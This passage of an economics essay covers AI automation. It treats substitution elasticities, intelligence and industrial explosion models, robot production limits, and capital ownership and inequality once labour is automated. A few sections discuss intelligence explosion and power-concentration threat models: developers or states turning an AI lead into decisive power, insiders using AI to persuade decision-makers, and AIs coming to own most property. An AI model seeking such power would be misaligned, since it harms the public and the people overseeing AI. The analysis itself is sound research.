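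One of these is copying. A company that wants more machine workers can build another data centre, whereas nobody knows how to raise the human birth rate by much. But in Kording and Marinescu's formula, a million extra copies increase I, so they run into the same ceiling as smarter machines. Copying avoids the ceiling only if the physical side grows too, which Smith expects robots to help with.

Smith's argument about tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people use but can't write down, bears more directly on who has power. The mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML's chipmaking machines are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does this, because hundreds of small tricks are spread across its workforce. He thinks China's refiners of rare-earth metals have built up a similar advantage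 over four decades, and that this is a big part of why China can cut off other countries' supplies.

AI might weaken such advantages. An American refinery could put sensors in its plant and recording glasses on its workers, then have AI suggest and test hundreds of small changes. This would require patient work with data more than genius. If it worked, firms that had fallen behind could catch up much faster, and owning the best plant would give a firm less control over everyone else.

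But a company needs a working plant before it can record anything, and China's refiners could install sensors too. If both sides learn equally fast, the leader stays ahead. The recordings would also shift power inside each firm, because a refinery worker's techniques would belong to the employer, much as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect a café manager's local knowledge to pass to headquarters.

### Whether past elasticities will still apply

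Every ceiling in these models depends on AI being unable to do part of the work. Restrepo finds that if AI can do all of the work, output grows as fast as compute, however hard it is to substitute one task for another.

The airfield example shows why. Suppose the airfield now has more planes than it can use, and each sortie takes one pilot and one mechanic, who can't do each other's jobs. With ten pilots and ten mechanics, the airfield flies ten sorties and earns 100 from each.

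If AI can only fly, adding 100 units of compute still leaves ten sorties, because there are still only ten mechanics. Pilots become so plentiful that they earn next to nothing, and the mechanics get nearly all the income. If AI can also do the repairs, and each sortie takes two units of compute for flying and three for repairs, the 100 units add 20 sorties, for a total of 30, and 1,000 units would bring the total to 210. There is no longer a ceiling, even though flying and repairs still can't substitute for each other.

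Each unit of compute now earns 20. A pilot saves two units and earns 40, and a mechanic saves three and earns 60. As compute grows from 100 units to 1,000, these wages don't change, but the workers' combined share of income falls from a third to less than 5 percent.

A study of this airfield while AI could only fly would have correctly found that compute could not replace mechanics at all, but that finding would not have helped predict what happened next. Estimates from past data have the same weakness. Kording and Marinescu's estimate of 0.6 comes from manufacturing, where workers supply muscle and dexterity as well as thought. Jones and Tonetti note that the elasticity between capital and labour differs from the elasticity among tasks once firms can change which tasks they automate. Kording and Marinescu allow that technology may turn physical tasks into virtual ones, as a video call can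 replace a business trip.

The old estimates still have some value. Restrepo describes where an economy ends up if AI learns to do every kind of work and compute grows without limit, but he gives no date. His result also depends on growth in the supply of energy and machines. Until AI can do nearly everything important, the remaining tasks limit output, as the mechanics did.

AI may never do some of the jobs it could do. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most jobs aren't important enough to automate, but he presents this only as a possibility, and it would be little comfort to the people who do those jobs. In his model, people keep a job when they do it for less than the compute would cost. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) summarise his view that AI can separate economic growth from human labour.

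Spending might give an early sign of which case applies. As intelligence gets cheaper, its share of spending should fall if the elasticity is below 1 and rise if it is above 1. But firms also spend more on AI when they discover new tasks it can do, so a few years of rising spending would fit either case. Employment may be easier to interpret. In the main version of Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if it pushes a larger share of workers into physical jobs. They take one recent American study to show that this share had changed little or even fallen.

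Pay would be a poor measure of how power had shifted. When AI can only fly the planes, a strike by the mechanics grounds all of them. Once AI can also do repairs, and the airfield has 100 units of compute, the same strike cuts sorties from 30 to 24. The mechanics' pay falls by about 40 percent, but they lose most of their ability to stop production. Whoever owns the compute may gain that ability. If the airfield used 1,000 units, a single owner could cut sorties from 210 to 10 by switching off the compute. If ten companies owned 100 units each, none of them could cut more than 20 sorties alone.

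## Whether AI can build the production it lacks, 2025 to 2026

The airfield could fly 210 sorties only because somebody had supplied 1,000 units of compute. Most of the models described so far either hold such equipment fixed or let it grow at a rate the modeller chooses. If AI can quickly build factories, chips and power stations, a shortage of them is temporary, and so is much of their owners' bargaining power.

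AI could ease the shortage by improving its own software so that existing chips do more work, or by directing machines that build more machines. Better software could come sooner because it doesn't require a new factory.

### More intelligence from the same chips

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software route might work. If AI systems matched expert human AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of such experts. The AI systems would improve the software, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. A developer can use new software almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

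Whether progress would speed up or fade depends partly on how fast good ideas run out. Economists describe this with a number, r. If research effort grows by 1 percent, software eventually becomes r percent more efficient. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, provided AI does all the research, r doesn't fall and nothing else runs short.

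Computing power is the most obvious thing that could run short, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how readily OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek replaced researchers with chips between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and got two opposite answers.

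Counting plain computing power gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would let extra thinking make up for a shortage of chips. Counting experiments close to the size of the company's largest models gives an elasticity of about zero, so extra thinking would add nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because the largest models grew so fast. If a calculation costs a tenth as much as before but a full-size experiment needs a hundred times as many calculations, the experiment costs ten times as much. Companies bought more computing power as it got cheaper, but they also kept paying for full-size experiments as those got more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

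Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations and a lot of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu's only source for spending on research computing was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company and year. With that ratio fixed, the second estimate depends mostly on whether companies hired fewer people when pay rose relative to the price of computing. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate isn't very secure either, since it fell to 0.89, just within the range for complements, when they measured the price of computing differently.

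A year later both of them co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls those findings inconclusive. The paper instead uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to examine how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one. It puts r at about 1, so each doubling of software efficiency has to double research effort for progress to keep its pace. A doubling adds about 4.5 points to the index, so each point has to raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent.

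Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent a point, compounded. They base this on Anthropic's Claude models, which gained 16 points after February 2025, and on reports from the company's engineers that Claude made them four times as productive. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and passing the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and recent points have probably added more than early ones, so acceleration could still begin soon.

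The 9 percent applies to people who use AI as an assistant, while the estimates of r above 1 apply to laboratories where AI does everything and never has to wait for chips. Neither shows how much computing power limits research. Past research effort included chips as well as people, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of AI researchers multiplied but the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, each extra researcher might add much less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments and training runs to future research.

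The main unknown is whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, a developer could multiply its intelligence without buying more chips, and chip owners would have little bargaining power over it. Otherwise, it would have to keep bargaining for chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way to find out more, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

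Even if AI improves rapidly, it might do so only in work that computers can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. An AI that became very good at designing training methods might still be poor at running a building site.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Hanson's 1998 model assumed that an economy could produce new capital instantly. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how long it might take. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to speed up later and more slowly than AI research. There is far more data on office work than on handling objects, and robots improve more slowly than algorithms. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it is ready, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

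In the first of their three stages, people still do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear phones whose cameras let AI watch and advise each of them, while it also plans the whole factory's work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that people who lose office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold.

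That seems too high. The threefold gain comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and top firms often have better equipment, which advice can't replace. Ten times the output would also need about ten times the steel and electricity, unless the AI found ways to use less of them.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and networks of factories can make more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed in two ways. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so the stock would double in about two years if all that value were new equipment. They think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. Their second estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one to two years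 because new factories are expensive and hard to build quickly, then shorten it again because AI would replace the office staff. Their main text settles on roughly a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years", which suggests how uncertain the estimate is.

Growth would then speed up as factories learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the records of other industries that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. Output would be 512 times its starting level after five and a quarter years, if supplies of materials and energy kept up.

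The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at a very small scale. Smaller things can generally copy themselves faster. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, and they conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can copy itself that fast, but they can't make turbines, and nobody has designed a tiny machine that can.

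### How fast an economy without workers could grow

Binder (2026) calculates the second stage in more detail in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that AI can do all human work, including controlling robots, but that there are no other new technologies. He starts with government tables from 2017 that show what each of 402 American industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it uses. He then replaces the workers with robots and chips, which the economy also has to produce.

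The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Suppose an economy has two products. Making one machine tool a year ties up half a machine tool and a quarter of a power plant, and making one power plant a year ties up one machine tool and half a power plant. An economy with two tools and one plant can then make exactly two more tools and one more plant in a year, doubling both. An economy with one tool and one plant leaves half its power unused until it has made more tools. Binder solves the same problem for hundreds of products and finds that output could double about once a year.

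This is much faster than today's growth, mainly because more output would be reinvested. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces equipment that has worn out. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be nobody to work in them, but robots would remove that limit.

A simple formula shows how much reinvestment matters:

g = s·a − δ

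Here g is the growth rate of capital, s is the share of output reinvested, a is annual output per unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If a is 0.9, δ is 0.1 and the economy reinvests everything, capital grows at a continuous rate of 80 percent a year and doubles in about 0.9 years. Doubling takes 2 years if the economy reinvests half its output and 8.7 years if it reinvests one-fifth. Binder's full tables give 20 months for an economy that reinvests half.

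The result also depends heavily on *a*. The figures for American manufacturing imply an *a* of about 0.48, and at that value capital doubles in 1.8 years under full reinvestment instead of 0.9. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from Binder's longer technical series, raises *a* by assuming that factories run as hard as they would in an emergency and that the economy drops equipment that only serves workers.

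Wassily Leontief, who invented these tables, used them in 1945 to predict how much steel America would need in 1950, and his prediction was within a couple of percentage points. That result supports using them to plan an expansion with familiar methods. An economy that had replaced every worker and grown a hundredfold would be much further from anything the tables have been tested on.

Today's economy also has very few of the robots and automated factories it would need. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models their buildup with an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and receives a fixed share of today's output each year. With the same values for a and δ, and starting from nothing, this sector would match the existing economy in 5.6 years if it received 1 percent of output a year, 3.7 years at 5 percent, and 2.1 years at 20 percent. Raising the share from 1 to 20 percent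 saves only 3.5 years because most of the growth comes from the sector reinvesting its own output.

In Binder's own simulation of 71 industries, overall production also takes several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

### How many robots people could build

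Denain and Rivière start from actual factories in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI. They assume that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, that buyers want as many as they can get, and that people still manage the expansion. They leave out any help robots might give in building more robots.

| Robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable yearly output by the end of 2030 | Harder but plausible |
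|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The recent doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide because manufacturers make so few of them and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Robotic arms are a much older product. Manufacturers made about 570,000 of them in 2025, and output had been doubling only every eight years.

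Building ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build the factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. That is a lot for one company but very little for the world. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that slow a motor down so that it can lift a heavy limb. All the suitable reducers now made would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that very strong demand could raise supply to enough for between 5 and 15 million a year by 2030.

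If 10 million humanoids each did the work of three people by running day and night, a year's production would add the equivalent of 30 million workers, or about 1 percent of the world's workforce. So even a successful expansion under human management would leave people doing most physical work in 2030. Binder's figure of tens of millions of robots within a few years is somewhat higher, but he assumes that AI already does all the cognitive work.

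### What could slow the machines down

Construction takes time, and Binder says that even with delays included, output would double in well under two years. The formula can show the effect of a delay. If new equipment takes L years to start producing, it comes from the smaller output of L years earlier, so g = s·a·e^(−gL) − δ. With the same values as before and everything reinvested:

| Delay before new equipment produces anything | Time for capital to double |
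|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years |
| 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 years | 5.2 years |

Tesla's factory in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory quickly takes 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant can take as little as 6 to 10 months. At those speeds, construction would slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it.

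Permits could matter more. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Binder replies that regulation would be very hard to keep in place everywhere, because a state or country that allowed the robots would become far richer than its neighbours. He also treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years at the start, but if every new plant needs a permit, the delay recurs with each round of growth. If production began ten years after investment, capital would take over five years to double, even if everyone reinvested everything. A country willing to allow the factories would also need someone to sell it chips and machine tools.

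Energy would slow growth too. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them would eventually do too much damage to the climate. An economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double. He thinks minerals are a smaller problem because mining is only about 1 percent of output, so the economy could afford much higher mining costs. This answers part of Fukuyama's claim that very fast growth would quickly exhaust resources, but doesn't address his point about land.

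Some tasks may resist automation. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because the people who did the other 19 can move to the last one. If production doubles every year, that leaves a little over four years to automate the last task. The argument depends on how easily people can learn that task. Former lorry drivers could move to checking deliveries, but they couldn't learn to polish mirrors for chipmaking machines in a few months, and the few people who have that skill could demand a great deal.

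Tacit skill is also hard to see in Binder's tables, which show how much a chip factory pays for its equipment but not how anyone makes it. Binder finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly affect growth, because robots and chips make up a small part of output. That finding accounts for high prices, but not for suppliers who can't or won't deliver. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* says that tooling and supply chains have always limited manufacturing more than design has.

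The best reply is that AI in this scenario can learn on the job as a skilled employee does, while existing plants keep running. The skill needed to make some parts may also be easier to copy than it looks. Denain and Rivière note that reducers need micrometre precision, whereas chips need nanometre precision, and that Chinese firms are already taking business from the established Japanese makers. For the products that are hardest to make, AI would first need access to the plants where people have the skill, and their owners could charge for access or refuse it.

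Readers of Binder's series also asked who would buy all these goods. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* wondered who would want a new car every other day. A reply compared this to building ever larger automated factories on an alien planet, where the natives' wants hardly matter. Machines can keep making machines as long as their owners want more of them, whether for profit or for war. Ordinary demand would also take a while to satisfy, since giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would require more than ten times today's physical output.

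Together, these objections make an initial doubling time of several years seem more likely than one year. They don't show that an industrial explosion is impossible if AI can do all the work, and they leave open whether AI will be able to.

### Who gains during the delay

While intelligence is cheap and production is still scarce, the owners of existing production are in a strong position. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might work in factories. Machine-tool makers, power companies and electricians could all profit. Competing AI developers might not, because their customers could switch between them.

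A developer with a large lead could still gain power before anyone built more factories. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations, such as cyberattacks, into a decisive one, and that people with privileged access to the best AI might use it to persuade important decision-makers. Neither requires much industrial production. A developer could also use its early profits to buy plants while their owners still valued them as ordinary factories.

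Once machines can build machines, a head start matters a great deal. If production doubles every year, a country that starts two years ahead has four times its rival's production. The speed of building new plants also matters. Suppose one country takes a year to bring a new plant into use and another takes two, so that the first country's capital doubles every 1.5 years and the second's every 2 years. The faster country could start with half as many machines and catch up in about six years. For this reason, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss on Forethought's podcast whether a country could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

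The advantage of owning scarce equipment would disappear as machines made more of it. A company that makes reducers could get very rich in the first few years by selling them at a high price to every robot manufacturer. But its customers' robots would eventually make reducers too, and the company would then have only what it had saved or bought with its profits. If it had taken shares in the robot companies as payment instead of cash, it would own part of the robots that now make reducers.

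## Who owns the machines once labour is automated, 2024 to 2026

Unlike the company that makes reducers, workers can't ask for shares as payment once a machine does their work for less. In December 2024, L Rudolf L argued that AI that can replace workers would therefore make existing fortunes more powerful and much harder to challenge.

### When money can buy talent

Rudolf L begins with how hard it is to turn money into results today. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, flew an aeroplane before Samuel Langley, who had far more money. Rich people often can't tell who is exceptionally talented, and many talented people would rather pursue their own ideas than someone else's. People who start with little therefore still have a chance to succeed.

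He argues that AI removes both obstacles. Once an AI has been shown to do good research, anyone who can pay for the chips can have a copy, and the copies will work on whatever the buyer wants. An investment fund that now searches for a few good founders could instead start hundreds of companies run by AI. Newcomers would no longer be able to use talent to get in, and the people with the most money could buy the most talent.

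He doesn't expect this to make people poor. By his calculation, American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before 1 percent of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That wouldn't take long if the economy doubled every few months. His best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well on income that doesn't come from work but hardly anyone can move up in society. He also doubts that voters would choose to equalise wealth. In the history he relies on, large falls in inequality came only from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague.

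Being able to buy talent might not protect established companies as well as he expects. One commenter on his essay pointed out that Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, even though it had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had its own chips, data, customers and large cash reserves. If Google's problem was slow decisions rather than a shortage of good people, more talent would not have solved it.

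### Old capital and new bottlenecks

Another commenter replied that capital would be a useless category after automation, because once labour stopped being scarce, value would move to whatever was scarce next, such as chip plants, electricity or rare-earth minerals. An ice cream truck and a rare-earth refinery are both capital, but only the refinery would give its owner much power. The commenter expected today's powerful companies to split over this, since Walmart and Apple need customers with money, while a company that sells only to other AI firms does not. Rudolf L answered that chip plants and power stations are capital too.

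Suppose all capital is worth 100, with homes worth 50, ordinary businesses 45 and chip plants 5. If chip plants become 20 times as valuable and nothing else changes, the total rises to 195.

| Owner | Share of all capital before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| A family with homes worth 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| An investor with 1% of everything | 1% | 1% |
| An investor with chip plants worth 1 | 1% | 10.3% |

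The family's share halves even though it loses no money, while the investor who owns a little of everything keeps the same share and doesn't have to guess where the next bottleneck will be. The commenter is therefore right that many of today's fortunes could fall in rank, but the new bottleneck can still concentrate capital among fewer owners than before.

### Why saving by the rich used to raise wages

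In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more formal case that the wealth gap between owners and everyone else would widen. They started with Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it. He reasoned that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. He found, for example, that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and he credited better money managers and a wider choice of investments.

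Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because machines needed workers. For example, a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. When owners save and buy more hammers, they earn less on each one and workers' wages rise as a result.

They compare this to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Say ten owners each sell 100 barrels of water at $10 a barrel, earning $10,000 in total. Each then digs a second well, and the price falls to $4. They now sell twice as much water but earn only $8,000 in total. Like competing sellers of intelligence, each owner had a reason to sell more, but together they made themselves poorer and their customers better off.

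The evidence mostly supports Trammell and Patel. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also argue that if it did, better machines would have accelerated growth in the richest economies, but growth there has been roughly steady for centuries. Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France, where capital was less plentiful in the middle of the twentieth century and received a smaller share of income. Trammell and Patel suggest that heavy regulation of capital at the time, or the way Piketty counted housing and worn-out equipment, could explain this.

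Full automation removes the correction, because new machines no longer need more workers. Capital can then keep growing without its returns falling much, and its share of income approaches 100 percent. Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2014.

Two other ways of catching up would disappear. Poor countries have often grown quickly by combining imported machines with their own cheap labour, which would no longer be worth much. Young people now start with little and save from their wages. Without wages, someone who spends an inheritance could probably never rebuild it.

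### Fifty years of compounding

Small differences in returns matter a great deal once most income comes from capital. Suppose three people each start with $1 million.

| Return | What the owner does | Fortune after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | reinvests everything | $1.08 billion |
| 10% a year | reinvests everything | $117 million |
| 10% a year | spends half the return | $11.5 million |

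The first fortune ends up about nine times as large as the second, and the second about ten times as large as the third, so thrift alone can create as large a gap in wealth as better investments do. The gap in returns can't last forever, because an investor whose fortune keeps growing faster than the economy eventually owns nearly all of it, and the fortune can then grow no faster than the economy does.

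Trammell and Patel expect the rich to get better returns partly because ordinary savers can't buy shares in many of the best AI companies. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. When a company's main asset is secret technology, outsiders struggle to judge its value, but a large investor can afford to investigate. In a very unequal world, companies would also have little reason to go public, since small investors would have hardly any money to invest.

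Trammell sounded less worried about this on Patel's podcast in June 2026. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long and that the long-term trend was still towards easier investing for everyone. A public listing lets ordinary savers share in later growth, but not in the gains early investors made before it.

### Who owns shares and what workers receive

The figures that Trammell and Patel give for 2023 show how unequally American households own public companies:

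| Households, by wealth | Share of household-owned public stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Its value comes mostly from an ageing building and the people living nearby. A robot company that needed land could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana for the price of a typical American house.

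Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is about 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well above 0.9 for public stock. They think the income Gini could reach about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

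Workers' share of American income is already unusually low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Changes of a few tenths of a point mean little because the figures are revised. The agency's earlier release, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, gave a lower figure, which the agency must since have revised upwards. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. If that share stays below half, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

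Pay is still rising, but more slowly than productivity. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that inflation-adjusted hourly pay grew 1.0 percent over the year, while output per hour grew 2.1 percent.

These numbers fit Trammell and Patel's prediction, but AI may have had little to do with them. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to companies moving factory jobs abroad, and more recently to automation and possibly AI. The economist Alex Imas, who took part in the June discussion with Trammell, said some research finds no decline once statisticians count income the same way every year. He also said any effect of AI was hard to see in the overall employment data.

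### Would a capital tax help?

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for larger fortunes. They argue that full automation should make redistribution easier in one respect, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard. In the fifty-year example, an annual tax of about 4.3 percent on the first fortune would reduce its annual growth from 15 percent to 10 percent, so it would no longer grow faster than the second.

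The tax has to be global because investors can put their new machines in another country if one country raises its tax. At a return of 5 percent a year, it takes roughly a decade for them to have twice as much capital abroad as at home, but at 100 percent it takes a year. The country that attracts the robots might also soon be too powerful for the others to punish. Natural resources such as land can't be moved, but they earn only about 5 percent of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

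In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot but doubts that it will reach 100 percent, because fast progress makes equipment obsolete. If a machine loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a return of 3 percent, it has to earn 33 percent a year to be worth buying. Capital can grow without limit only if every additional machine earns that much.

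Obsolescence slows accumulation less than this suggests. A robot that costs $100 has to earn $33 in its first year. If the same robot costs $70 a year later, it has to earn only $23, so investors will keep buying robots even as each one becomes less useful. Binder's lower estimate of factories' potential annual output, about 48 percent of the value of their capital, would also exceed the required 33 percent, although a shortage of land or energy might eventually reduce output per dollar of capital. Inequality could also become extreme long before capital received all income. If the richest 1 percent owned 54 percent of all capital, as they do of public stock, and capital received 80 percent of income, they would get 43 percent of all income without working.

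Albrecht's second objection is that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax. If the government takes half of all capital income, machines have to earn 10 percent before tax, and investors stop building any that earn less. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. Albrecht points out that investment shrinks more when machines are better at replacing workers. A global tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing.

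Whether workers lose overall depends on how much of their income still comes from wages. Suppose a tax takes a fifth of capital income, shrinks both wages and capital income by 30 percent, and the government gives workers all the revenue:

| | Wages before the tax | Capital income before the tax | Wages after | Payments to workers | Workers' total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most income comes from work | 60 | 40 | 42 | 5.6 | 47.6 |
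| Little income comes from work | 10 | 90 | 7 | 12.6 | 19.6 |

The same tax makes workers worse off in the first economy and nearly doubles their income in the second. With these numbers, the tax starts to help workers once wages fall below about 32 percent of income. Albrecht's warning therefore matters most in the early years of automation, and Trammell and Patel's proposal makes more sense later.

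Even then, the tax would make the economy much smaller over time. If it reduced growth from 30 percent a year to 25, the economy would be 87 times its original size after twenty years instead of 190. In a later note, Trammell accepts that a flat tax on spending, paid out equally to everyone, would avoid this loss because it doesn't discourage saving. But owners pay no spending tax while they reinvest everything, so the tax could give everyone a good income and still leave a few people in control of production.

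### Whether property rights would survive

The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but finds the assumptions absurd. They assume that AIs can do everything better than people, yet people still own the AIs and decide what to do with them. If the law lets AIs own property, he expects those that invest for profit to end up with nearly all property. If it doesn't, he thinks AIs would find it hard to do business. He also points out that groups with great wealth but little power have often had their property taken.

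Zvi sees less of a problem with inequality itself. He would happily live in a world where he had a thousand times his present wealth and somebody else owned a galaxy. He worries that people can turn wealth into political power, and that anyone without capital or valuable labour would depend on charity from the government or the rich.

Trammell and Patel reply to some of this in their essay. They think people could keep a say in government after their work stopped mattering, if societies planned for it. They compare this to exercise, which people used to get from physical work and now get at the gym. They also mention that many people might still have the power to cause destruction. A commenter on the essay objected that a government facing that threat would have a strong reason to want fewer people.

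If courts stopped enforcing property rights, today's owners would lose their advantage, but nobody else would necessarily gain it. Control might pass to whoever commanded the robots guarding the factories.

### Work that people want from other people

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people might still have something valuable to sell after automation simply because they are human. In 1810, 81 percent of Americans worked in farming, compared with about 1 percent two centuries later, and most of the workers machines replaced found kinds of work nobody had imagined. He expects people to keep preferring human company, art and conversation. He also thinks Trammell and Patel are inconsistent to assume that envy will persist in a world of plenty while ignoring that people will still want each other.

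The farming example is less comforting if AI can do the new jobs too. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei expects that it will, because AI is coming to match the general range of human mental abilities rather than a few particular skills. If he is right, Thompson's case depends on jobs for which customers insist on a person.

In one experiment, Imas tested whether people will pay extra for human involvement. He offered them an art print and told some that a person had made it and others that AI had. When only one copy existed, people would pay much more for the human print. When there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value, but the AI print was worth the same to them as before. He thinks buyers had valued a connection with the artist. He expects the same preference to matter in ordinary jobs, such as that of a doctor who explains a diagnosis after machines have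 done everything else. But he says nobody has collected the data needed to estimate how much of the economy such work could support.

Trammell doubts that it will be much. He imagines a Mongolian several centuries ago trying to predict how people would spend their money once machines made yurts, yogurt and horse rides cheap. The Mongolian might expect people to soon have enough of these and spend all the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. People may be finding new uses for computing in the same way. According to Patel, renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost more in June 2026 than three years earlier, even though much better chips had since appeared, because people had found more valuable uses for H100s.

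Imas and Trammell agree that workers' share of income depends on whether people tire of machine-made goods faster than inventors come up with new ones. If they do, they will spend more of their money on each other's work, and workers' share could stay high; otherwise it will shrink.

Patel added that some owners might never want to spend much. Mark Zuckerberg can hire dancers and martial arts instructors, but most of his wealth stays in Meta, which uses its money to build data centres. If owners reinvest 90 percent of their income and spend half of the rest on human services, workers receive 5 percent of it. Imas replied that most rich people eventually want admiration more than money, and that past industrialists built libraries. Patel thought they did so because they were going to die. Trammell said that some people had always mainly wanted to accumulate wealth, but that their heirs or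 foundations had spent it. Owners could prevent this if they lived much longer or had the kind of machine managers that Christiano had described.

Even well-paid human work would give people less power than they have now, because a strike by every therapist and ballet dancer would upset their customers but wouldn't stop any factories.

### Profits from chips, models or factories

AI could produce fortunes much larger than any in history. Amodei compares today's richest people with John D. Rockefeller, whose wealth was about 2 percent of annual American output. The equivalent today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei thinks AI developers, chip makers and perhaps companies that build AI applications could together earn $3 trillion a year and be worth $30 trillion. A 5 percent stake in these companies would then be worth $1.5 trillion.

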